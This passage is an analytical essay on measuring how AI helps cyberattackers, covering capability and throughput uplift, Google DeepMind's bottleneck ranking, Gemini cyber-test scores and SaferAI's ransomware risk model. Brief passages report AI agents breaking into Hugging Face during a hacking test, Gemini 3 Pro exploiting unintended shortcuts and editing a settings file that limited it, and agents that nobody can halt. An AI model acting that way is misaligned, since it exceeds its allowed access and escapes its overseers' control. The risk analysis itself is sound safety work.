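The jump from 1% to 99% also depends on the attempts being independent, and attempts often fail for a shared reason. In the table below, an attacker keeps trying one network. In the middle column, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success on any network. In the right-hand column, nine in ten networks are immune and each attempt on the others has a 1% chance, so the average chance on a first attempt is still 0.1%.

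| Attempts on one network | Chance of success if all networks are equally weak | Chance of success if one network in ten is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% |

The two cases look almost identical after ten attempts but very different after 5,000, so an assessor can't tell from a short test which one applies. But an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can avoid the 10% ceiling by trying 5,000 different networks once each, which gives a 99% chance of at least one success in both cases. Repetition is therefore a much better substitute for skill in ordinary crime than in an attack on a specific, well-defended target.

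AI models show a similar mixture of easy and hard cases. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average improved much more slowly, because a few problems and requests had a tiny chance of success on any one attempt. As the average success rate approached 100%, the remaining failures shrank only as a power of the number of attempts. With an exponent of one half, for instance, four times as many attempts would halve them. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell faster than this, because attackers could get it to comply with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard cases to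 slow the average down.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an average success rate doesn't reveal this kind of variation, and that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. They also distinguish the chance that at least one attempt succeeds from the chance that all of them do. Which chance matters depends on the attacker, since a thief who can retry freely needs one success, while a spy has to avoid detection at every step.

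Failed attempts can also have consequences. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of permanently locking the attacker out, the attacker's overall chance of success never exceeds about 9%, no matter how many attempts the AI can make.

### Autonomy as a way of doing the work

Capability and throughput uplift describe what an attacker gains, whereas autonomy describes how the work gets done. A professional who hands the work to agents, as the state-sponsored group did in the 2025 espionage campaign, gets extreme throughput uplift, and a novice who does the same gets extreme capability uplift. When Rodriguez and colleagues choose attacks for their own benchmark, they give priority to those in which AI could offer substantial "capability" or "throughput uplift", and autonomous systems aren't among the criteria. If autonomy adds nothing else, only unintended harm, such as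 the Medicare breach, needs a category of its own.

One reply is that an attack can grow much larger when it doesn't need people to run it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that fully autonomous systems could attack many targets at once, without stopping, because they don't have to wait for an operator. But this is still a difference in quantity, which the existing terms of expected harm can account for.

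A better argument for treating autonomous-system risk as a separate category is that people can call an attack off. CNAS's report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that automating the whole attack chain would undermine people's ability to de-escalate. Two governments whose agents attacked each other's networks within minutes might do damage that neither would have approved. An agent running on stolen computers might continue a gang's campaign even after police arrested the gang. The usual calculation of expected harm leaves out whether anyone can stop the attack.

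An attack that uses an AI agent belongs under capability or throughput uplift as long as a person picks the target and can halt the agent. Listing it again under autonomous-system risk would count it twice. Once nobody can halt the agent, its operator's intentions matter much less, and a deliberate attack starts to resemble an accident.

### Many novices or one strong group

The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to define cumulative uplift, in which many novices together upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as opposed to uplift that helps a single actor mount a large attack. Both kinds can add the same expected harm. Suppose 10,000 novices each attempt one attack that would do $200,000 of damage, and AI raises each novice's chance of success by half a percentage point. That adds an expected 50 successes and $10 million of harm. AI would also add $10 million of expected harm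 if it raised one group's chance of carrying out an attack that would do $20 million of damage from 10% to 60%.

A trial of the usual size would probably miss such a small gain among the novices. The two kinds of harm also differ in ways the total doesn't show. Fifty break-ins can overwhelm responders, while a single strong group might cause a blackout that no number of small thefts would add up to.

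*Toward Quantitative Modeling* has some evidence on which targets the extra attackers would choose. In its ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. The results for infrastructure were less clear, because the number of attackers rose more for large targets but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

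New attackers may also be more willing to do harm. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated ability from skill, and that AI is widening the gap. He argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their long training also instils a moral code, and that people who get the ability from a machine skip this training. Schneier gives no figures, and there are counterexamples, including the virologist in Aum Shinrikyo and many skilled criminal hackers. The argument is probably stronger for medicine and biology than for hacking, which many people learn outside any profession.

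Capability and throughput uplift are still different, but the gain per person is a poor guide to importance, because assessors also have to estimate how many people would get it and what those people would attack.

### Schneier's speed, scale, scope and sophistication

Schneier divides the subject differently. Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021) quotes his warning that people will use AI systems to hack us, and that AI systems will become hackers themselves, working at unprecedented "speed, scale, and scope". By 2024 he had added a fourth dimension, sophistication. Schneier on Security's *How AI Will Change Democracy*, adapted from a talk that May, illustrates all four with examples from outside cybersecurity.

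| Dimension | Schneier's example | Nearest of the three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Share trading faster than any person can manage | Throughput uplift |
| Scale | Millions of AI-controlled social media accounts | Throughput uplift |
| Scope | Enforcement so broad that nobody can evade some laws | None |
| Sophistication | New strategies in the board game Go | Capability uplift at the ceiling |

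This division separates speed from scale, which throughput uplift combines even though slow and fast defenders have different reasons to fear them. It also covers breadth. An attacker who knows only payroll software and then becomes able to attack phones and factory controls may be no faster or more sophisticated than other attackers, but has many more possible victims. Schneier's idea of hacking is also broader, since he compares finding a loophole in a law to finding a flaw in software. Google DeepMind worded the three categories for cyberattacks, so they leave out such loopholes.

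Schneier also says that changes of degree can become changes of kind, which generalizes the point about repetition. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which he wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron in October 2025, applies the four dimensions to AI attackers. Schneier, Adkins and Evron argue that an agent that excels in one dimension can be useful even if it isn't better than people at the task.

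But the four dimensions describe the AI's performance without comparing it to what the user could already do without the AI. A model that writes fairly sophisticated malware may greatly expand what a novice can do and be useless to a spy agency, yet it would get the same sophistication score in both cases.

### Misuse and accident

Another common division is between intended and unintended harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some AI companies' frameworks separate deliberate misuse of a model's cyber abilities from unintentional hazards. This division covers accidents, even those in which a person stays in charge. For example, an engineer might install faulty AI-written code and bring down a hospital's records system. None of the three categories clearly includes that kind of accident.

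The division leaves out who gains an ability and how many attacks to expect, and some events fall on both sides of it. Stuxnet, a worm that targeted Iranian nuclear facilities, also infected computers in several other countries. In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test, and they broke into Hugging Face. In both cases, someone wanted an attack but not everything it did. Assessors would do better to ask whether anyone wanted the particular harm and whether anyone could have stopped it.

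### Biological weapons as a test

The categories should also apply to biological weapons if they are more than a description of hacking. Capability uplift applies easily, and most trials in biology test for it. Throughput uplift applies less well because much of the work is physical. Copying a malicious program costs almost nothing, and an agent can try it on another machine at once, whereas every laboratory attempt uses materials, equipment and somebody's time. Living things also grow at their own pace however fast the AI works, and each purchase gives a supplier or the police a chance to notice.

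If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A program that makes one attempt a minute reaches that number in less than 12 hours, while a laboratory team that makes one a month needs almost 58 years. If AI advice raised the team's chance to 5% per attempt, it would need 14 attempts, which would take just over a year. Improving each attempt helps a team like this far more than any realistic increase in the number of attempts.

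The damage term also favours a focus on capability. A criminal who robs small firms has to keep doing it to make a living, but a contagious disease spreads by itself, so one success could be enough. (Some cyberattacks share this feature, as the Morris worm showed.)

AI can speed up the part of a biological project that happens on a computer, such as reading and planning. If that part takes 20% of the time, doing it instantly would make the whole project only 1.25 times as fast. If machines also did the laboratory work four times as fast, the whole project would be five times as fast.

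Laboratory automation could bring that kind of change. Robots can handle many routine steps, and some companies run experiments for remote customers. Automation allows more attempts at once and reduces the need for skilled workers, though it doesn't remove the wait while something grows. More attempts don't help if they all repeat the same mistake, but an AI system that studied each failure and revised the plan would make repetition much more productive.

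A company that runs a remote laboratory can check who its customers are and what they order, a control that personal computers don't offer. A group with its own equipment would escape that check, but it would need money and probably some expertise. The earliest gains from automation would therefore most likely be throughput uplift for well-funded specialists. Novices would get capability uplift if a service could turn a plain request into finished laboratory work, much as coding agents now do with simulated break-ins. An AI agent that could place such orders itself would no longer need a person to do the physical work, and autonomous-system risk would then apply to biology too.

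## Ranking concerns by the bottlenecks of an attack

A biological project still has to wait for laboratory work, however quickly AI plans the experiments. Cyberattacks also have slow and expensive phases, and Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from these when ranking AI threats. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, so many more attacks would become practical if AI could do it in a day. Speeding up a phase that already takes only an afternoon would change very little.

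Their method has four stages:

1. Choose a "basket" of attacks that represents what real attackers do.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack, meaning the phases that are hardest or most expensive.
3. Test AI models on tasks taken from those bottlenecks.
4. Combine the results into the cost differential score, which is higher the more a model could save an attacker.

The idea of a basket comes from measuring inflation. Statisticians price the same basket of food, rent and other goods every month to see how the cost of living changes. Rodriguez and colleagues want to use the same method to track how the cost of a cyberattack changes as models improve.

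### The seven attacks in the basket

To fill the basket, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, Mandiant's records of real breaches, and a database of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. They used three criteria:

- **Prevalence:** how often the attack occurs.
- **Severity:** how much financial loss, disruption or reputational damage it can do, and how sensitive the stolen data is.
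- **Likely benefit from AI:** whether AI could offer attackers substantial capability or throughput uplift.

The third criterion leaves out autonomous systems, so an attack would get no extra priority if the main worry were that nobody could stop the AI that was carrying it out.

| Attack type | How it works | Example | One bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A fraudulent message tricks someone into opening a file or giving away a password | Leak of Democratic National Committee emails, 2016 | Gathering information about the target |
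| Malware | Harmful software steals, locks or destroys data | WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Evading detection |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic knocks a service offline | Attack on the internet company Dyn, 2016 | Generating enough traffic |
| Man-in-the-middle | The attacker secretly intercepts traffic between two parties | Superfish adware, 2015 | Getting into position on the network |
| SQL injection | The attacker enters database commands into a form on a website | TalkTalk data breach, 2015 | Finding a vulnerable form |
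| Zero-day attack | The attacker exploits a flaw that has no patch | Stuxnet, 2010 | Finding the flaw |
| Cross-site scripting | Malicious code on a trusted web page runs in visitors' browsers | Attacks on Roundcube webmail, 2024 | None given |

The bottlenecks come from Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues list several bottlenecks for each attack type except cross-site scripting. The types overlap, since Stuxnet was malware as well as a zero-day attack, and a phishing email often carries malware. An AI model that writes better malware could therefore make several types of attack easier at once.

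Bias in the misuse records affects the conclusions. The records come from Google's study of how known "advanced persistent threat" groups (well-resourced hackers, often backed by a state) from more than 20 countries used its AI model, Gemini. These groups could already hack, so their requests show how AI speeds up professionals but provide much less evidence about what it lets beginners do. The records also omit attackers who used another company's model or whom Google failed to notice.

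A fixed basket also misses attackers switching to cheaper methods, just as a fixed basket of goods misses shoppers switching to cheaper products when economists measure inflation. Suppose an attacker can get into a company by phishing for $10,000 or with a zero-day for $12,000, and AI halves the cost of the zero-day. The cheapest way in falls from $10,000 to $6,000, though the price of phishing hasn't changed. A basket based on past habits would give the zero-day too little weight. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket, but they can only update it after some attackers have switched.

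### What ten experts thought the phases cost

Rodriguez and colleagues also wanted figures for the second stage, so they chose thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that had caused exceptional damage or could have done so. The list includes Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, NotPetya, the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax.

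Ten specialists in offensive security at Google each assessed two of the attacks. They estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending, on equipment for example, the survey's standard attacker would need to replicate each phase. This attacker was a median Google expert without AI. The specialists gave ranges and rated their own confidence. Seven of the attacks had two assessors each. The other six had one, and a second expert commented anonymously afterwards. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

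| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Weaponization takes the largest average share of an attack's cost, followed by reconnaissance, but the last phase, actions on objectives, has the highest average cost in dollars, almost entirely because of SolarWinds. SolarWinds was an espionage campaign, discovered in 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and then spied on some of the customers who installed it. Without SolarWinds, the last phase averages 11% of an attack's cost and $16,500. If the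 averages cover all thirteen attacks, the last phase must have accounted for about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds.

The averages almost certainly cover all thirteen attacks, because four of the phases average less than 10%, which would be impossible if each average included only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck. Weaponization therefore accounted for less than 10% of the cost in four of the attacks and, on average, roughly half of it in the other nine. The experts also found that costs were spread more evenly across phases in the large data breaches than in other kinds of attack.

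The figures come from ten experts at one company, with one or two estimates per attack, so the decimal places mean little. The order of the top two phases is more credible, because weaponization's share is nearly twice that of reconnaissance. The salary is far above what most criminals earn, but this should matter little for the shares, because a phase that takes 36 of an attack's 100 working days accounts for 36% of the labour cost at any wage.

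A more serious problem is that the experts had detailed descriptions of the attacks, so they knew which route had worked. A real attacker also spends resources on routes that fail. Most of these failures probably happen while the attacker is studying the target and looking for a usable flaw, so the true shares for reconnaissance and weaponization may be even higher.

The thirteen attacks are also famous disasters, while the basket consists mostly of everyday techniques. A gang that sends ordinary phishing emails with a purchased malware kit doesn't spend a third of its budget on weaponization. The shares will also become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum points out that flaws keep appearing and disappearing, and that a capability that looks advanced today may become common defensive practice.

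### How much a cheaper phase saves

The shares limit how much AI can save an attacker by improving any single phase. The calculation is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to work out how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. If a phase takes a share p of the total cost and AI makes that phase s times cheaper, then:

Whole attack becomes cheaper by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

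Weaponization accounts for a share p = 0.3594 of the attack's cost. If AI cuts the cost of that phase to a tenth, the total cost falls by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.6406 + 0.0359), or about 1.5, so a $100,000 attack would cost about $67,700. Even if weaponization were free, the factor would rise only to about 1.6, because the other phases would still cost about $64,100.

If AI makes reconnaissance ten times cheaper as well, the two phases have a combined share of 0.5514, and the factor is 1 ÷ (0.4486 + 0.0551), or about 2. The attack now costs about $50,400. A group with a fixed budget could afford about twice as many attacks, a substantial gain in throughput but much less than a tenfold one. To make the whole attack ten times cheaper, AI would have to make every phase ten times cheaper, or make some phases nearly free and the rest much cheaper.

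These figures describe an average attack, but most attacks differ from it. In the four cases where weaponization was not a bottleneck, making it ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost by less than 10%. In an attack where weaponization accounts for half the cost, the same improvement would reduce the total by about 45%.

The bottlenecks also change. Once weaponization costs a tenth as much, it makes up only about 5% of the new, lower total and no longer counts as a bottleneck. Exploitation's average share rises from 9.82% to more than 14%, and delivery's from 8.3% to about 12%, so both now exceed the 10% threshold although neither phase has become harder. Testers who kept examining only the original bottlenecks would miss the phases where further AI help mattered most.

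Amdahl's law applies to the cost of an attack and doesn't measure its chance of success. Sending a malicious email costs almost nothing, but if the mail filter stops 99 out of 100, most attacks fail at delivery. The experts estimated what it would take to repeat attacks that had already got past such obstacles, so a phase that is cheap to attempt but usually fails can look unimportant in their figures.

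### The 2025 test

For the third stage, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. Each required the model to attack a computer system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some challenges involved a flaw in a single service, while others required the model to avoid detection software or work its way through a small simulated network. Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn.

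The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges. These were both of the trivial ones, which only check that a model can follow instructions, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success varied a good deal by skill:

| Skill | Success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
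| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The counts in the last column are worked out from the percentages. If each challenge belongs to one skill, they are the only whole numbers that fit the four rates and add up to 11 out of 50. There is little evidence for each skill, and one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled that skill's rate.

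Gemini often failed because it got the details of a command wrong or invented options that didn't exist. It also relied on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Command errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each command right 95% of the time and can't recover from an error will complete a sequence of five commands 77% of the time, but a sequence of thirty only 21% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues think this may explain why Gemini did better in operational security, where the challenges depended less on long sequences of perfect commands.

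They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. The NCSC came to a similar view that May. The test supports the first conclusion for that model, but it doesn't directly support the one about speed and scale, because the published results don't include completion times or the number of targets attacked. That conclusion probably owes more to the misuse records, which come from groups that were already capable.

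The test and the survey also suggest different priorities. Gemini performed best at staying hidden, which Rodriguez and colleagues connect mainly with installation and with command and control. The experts attributed only 9.6% of an attack's cost to those two phases combined, so AI help with them could save an attacker little. Yet Flynn and colleagues argue that AI could be particularly effective at evasion and long-term access, and that existing tests of these skills are weak. Both positions are reasonable, because hiding may take few days of work, but an intruder who does it badly loses all the work put into the earlier phases.

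### Later Gemini models

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the 12 hard challenges. Google kept using them, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives scores of six for the Gemini 2.5 models and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Part of that rise may come from changes in the testing. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it allowed the 2.0 models only 10 to 30 attempts, compared with 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt has about a 26% chance of solving a challenge in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 75. But Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain the later jump from six to 11. Better tools might explain some of that jump, because only Gemini 3 Pro had a web search tool and some other additions, and it could take more steps. Google warns against strict comparisons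 between the models.

Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges. Google's experts read the records of those attempts, judged that the model could probably have solved them the intended way, and counted both challenges as solved.

With the old test nearly solved, Google had already commissioned a harder one. The new test has 13 challenges that simulate complete attacks and cover all seven attack types in the basket. In each one, the model might have to study a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines behind it and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none from start to finish, so Google judged that the model had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks but not the company's critical threshold.

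Google's way of counting successes could produce both a score of 11 out of 12 on single tasks and a score of zero out of 13 on complete attacks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each stage on any one attempt. It will almost certainly complete a single stage at least once in 75 attempts. A complete attack with four such stages has only a 0.01% chance per attempt (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the model would succeed within 75 attempts less than 1% of the time. Each stage of the new challenges was probably harder as well.

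A human attacker, however, can use the model for one stage at a time and keep whatever works instead of starting again after every failure. Such an attacker could finish all four stages in about 40 attempts on average. For them, the single-task score may be the better guide to how much the model would help.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, describes the next model as more capable at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but still below the critical threshold. By then, the result of zero out of 13 was becoming a poor guide to what AI could do. In April 2026, five months after the Gemini 3 Pro report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

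Google launched Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that the first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders in the company's Fairwind Program. Google says the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. A single success that a company chooses to publicise is much weaker evidence than a score, because it doesn't show how often the model failed or how much help it had. The claim still matters because finding unknown flaws is the first bottleneck that Rodriguez and colleagues list for zero-day attacks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had done badly even at exploiting flaws in prepared challenges.

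### What the scores leave out

Rodriguez and colleagues did not publish a cost differential score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the measures they had proposed to combine, they reported only the success rate. They also charted potential savings by phase for six of the attack types, but gave no formula for turning success rates into savings.

Such a formula would be hard to find. A simple one might assume that a model which solves 30% of malware challenges removes 30% of the cost of weaponization. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, that would reduce the cost of an average attack by about 11%, which is at least plausible. But if Gemini 3 Pro removed eleven-twelfths of the cost of every phase, attacks would cost a twelfth as much, which is hard to believe of a model that couldn't complete any of the new attacks.

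Google describes the challenges as a proxy for uplift because it expects AI to save attackers resources by automating these skills. But the challenges test a model working alone, and uplift depends on what a person can do with the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed by mistyping a command, which a skilled user could correct in seconds, so its scores probably understate its value to a professional. They may also overstate its value to a novice, since novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone in the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues.

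The challenges can't measure changes in the number of attacks either. A criminal who wants to rob a thousand small firms needs to know what each attempt costs and whether a model that succeeds once can succeed again on differently configured networks, and the challenges don't test either. Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering. This is evidence of throughput uplift, but only for the easier parts of an attack.

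For capability uplift, the survey's use of an expert as its standard attacker is a bigger problem, because a step that is easy for an expert may be impossible for a novice. Installation accounts for only 3.2% of the expert's total cost, so AI that did it for free would save the expert very little. But if a novice can get a working exploit and always loses access when the victim's computer restarts, the same help would turn certain failure into possible success, even though it ranks last in importance by the expert's figures.

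The experts also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need for each phase, so the survey covers two skill levels, both far above a beginner's. Researchers could repeat it for attackers at each skill level and let the experts answer "impossible". A bottleneck would then be a phase that either takes too many resources or can't be completed by that attacker, and AI help with the second kind would be capability uplift.

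The method doesn't measure autonomous-system risk. Flynn and colleagues mention fully automated attacks, but as one way AI could make attacks "faster, cheaper, or easier". This description covers an attacker who delegates work to an agent, since the agent replaces paid labour. A test of a model working alone is arguably better evidence about such delegated attacks than about help for human hackers. But a cost score can't show whether anyone could stop the agent. It also can't account for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which had no human attacker whose costs could fall.

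Google examines that danger separately. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of 11 tests of whether it could understand and exploit its own situation, for example by editing a settings file that limited its output. It also passed one of four tests of whether it could pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) keeps the two risks separate, placing cyberattacks under misuse and covering loss of control in its own part.

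A model's skill at hacking and its tendency to escape control are different, so it makes sense to test them separately. But the results have no common unit. A manager who can afford one more safeguard can't compare two extra passes on a stealth test with a 10% fall in the cost of phishing. Ranking by bottlenecks can therefore help order concerns about attackers, but it can't show whether autonomous systems are a greater or lesser concern.

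### What defenders can use

The method is more useful to someone defending a particular network, who needs to know which phases AI is likely to change and can ignore the overall score. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest comparing those phases with the defences already in place. If AI has become good at hiding inside networks, an organisation that spends nearly all of its security budget on keeping intruders out has a gap in its defences, even if it has never suffered an AI-assisted attack.

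Security teams can also use the findings to rehearse for attacks. Many organisations already pay specialists to imitate a known group of attackers and see whether anyone notices. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of APT42, an Iranian state-sponsored group that uses social engineering to spy on charities, journalists, academics and others. A team imitating APT42 could add AI in the phases where attackers have used it and where tests suggest it works, so that the rehearsal is closer to future attacks.

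The cost shares have a further use, which is to estimate how much a defence would cost the attacker. Suppose AI has made weaponization ten times cheaper, so that the $100,000 attack costs $67,700. The defender wants to bring the cost back up to $100,000 by making one other phase harder:

| Phase | Original cost | Cost needed to cancel the saving | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $19,200 | $51,500 | 2.7 times |
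| Delivery | $8,300 | $40,600 | 4.9 times |
| Installation | $3,200 | $35,500 | 11 times |

Installation costs an attacker $3,200, so AI can't save them more than that, but a defender can raise the cost without limit. A phase where AI saves attackers little may therefore still be a good place to stop an attack. Letting only approved programs run on a company's computers might well make installation more than eleven times as expensive. Making reconnaissance 2.7 times as expensive may be harder, because much of the information attackers collect is on public websites and staff profiles, where the company has little control over who reads it.

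Weaponization takes the most effort on average, and it is the phase the victim can do least about, because it happens on the attacker's own computers. The AI developer has more influence there. If its safeguards make a model refuse to write an exploit, or force the attacker to spend days getting around the refusals, AI saves the attacker less effort. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring safeguards by how much effort they add to each phase. A safeguard that an attacker can avoid by switching to an unrestricted model would add almost none.

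## Ranking concerns by expected harm

If AI makes an attack cheaper, criminals may attack more often, choose different victims or keep the savings. A score based on bottlenecks would be the same for all three outcomes, although the damage would differ greatly. Quantitative risk models estimate the damage, usually in dollars a year.

The approach comes from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study that estimated the likelihood of various reactor failures. Critics disputed its figures, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that most accident risk came from seemingly minor events, and such events led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. The research organisation SaferAI uses this history in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* to argue that rough numbers can be useful before they are accurate.

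*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., December 2025) gives SaferAI's own rough numbers. It applies the general method of a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Nine scenarios

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Barrett and colleagues graded attackers on RAND's scale, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top operations of the most capable states. They left out unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid, and ones where they expected AI to make little difference.

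| Attacker | Scenarios | Reported effect of late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Invoice fraud by phishing | Largest proportional rise in expected harm |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing passwords for resale | Data theft: many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Large firms: lower expected harm |
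| OC4 | Sabotage of a small power utility; sabotage of a large one | Large utility: little help with sophisticated exploits |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower expected harm |

Barrett and colleagues estimated the four terms of expected harm for every scenario. They divided the chance of success into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue, and included a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

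### A ransomware gang without AI

The scenario with the fullest published figures concerns gangs of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steal files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Each gang is an "affiliate", which means that it rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group. The estimates without AI are as follows:

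- Actors: 10 gangs. Barrett and colleagues started from 700 affiliates worldwide and repeatedly narrowed the number, for example to those of the right size and those that both steal and encrypt data. The plausible range is 1 to 40.
- Attempts: 200 per gang per year. The gang's working hours suggested 150, past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together suggested 400.
- Success: 6.4%. The gang has to get in (60%), run its code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), find the valuable systems (85%), spread to them (65%), collect files (90%), stay in contact with its malware (90%), copy the files out (85%) and encrypt the originals (80%). Multiplying the nine figures gives 6.4%.
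- Damage: about $0.8 million per success. Recovery costs the victim $650,000. The average ransom is $550,000, but only 30% of victims pay, which adds $165,000.

Expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

### From benchmark scores to changed estimates

To add AI to this calculation, Barrett and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has about 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They tied each factor to one benchmark, so a better BountyBench score changes the estimated chance of breaking in, and a better Cybench score changes that of spreading through the network.

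Barrett and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to judge how much a benchmark score should change each factor. They approached 43, and nine took part. They typically asked how likely the gang would be to complete a step with an AI that could solve every task up to a named one. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 answers, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasons and answered again.

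This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario. For the other eight, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. It also estimated the ransomware scenario, which allows a comparison. These are its most likely values for the factors that changed most:

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
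|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts had put gangs, attempts and damage each at half the human figures, their total would have been an eighth as large. This helps to explain why the increase in total harm estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times larger.

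Barrett and colleagues combined the simulated experts' answers by drawing 100,000 random samples from the estimated ranges. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely total was $103 million a year, and the middle 90% of samples ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely total was $196 million, and the middle 90% ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

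The $103 million figure can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline to judge how much AI adds. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and lies well below its average. Multiplying the most likely values with AI in the same way gives about $260 million for the AI of late 2025, roughly two and a half times the baseline, and $590 million for AI that solves both benchmarks, almost six times. Even this comparison is crude, because multiplying best guesses doesn't give a best guess for the total.

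### Whether uplift followed skill

Barrett and colleagues found no strong link between an attacker's skill and the increase in expected harm. With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose most in the amateurs' phishing scenario and fell in the top state espionage scenario, but there was no steady trend between them. The scenarios are a weak test of this link because no two of them involve the same attack by different attackers. Two pairs keep the attacker the same and change the size of the target. Phishing may have had the largest increase because AI is good at writing emails, regardless of the attacker's skill.

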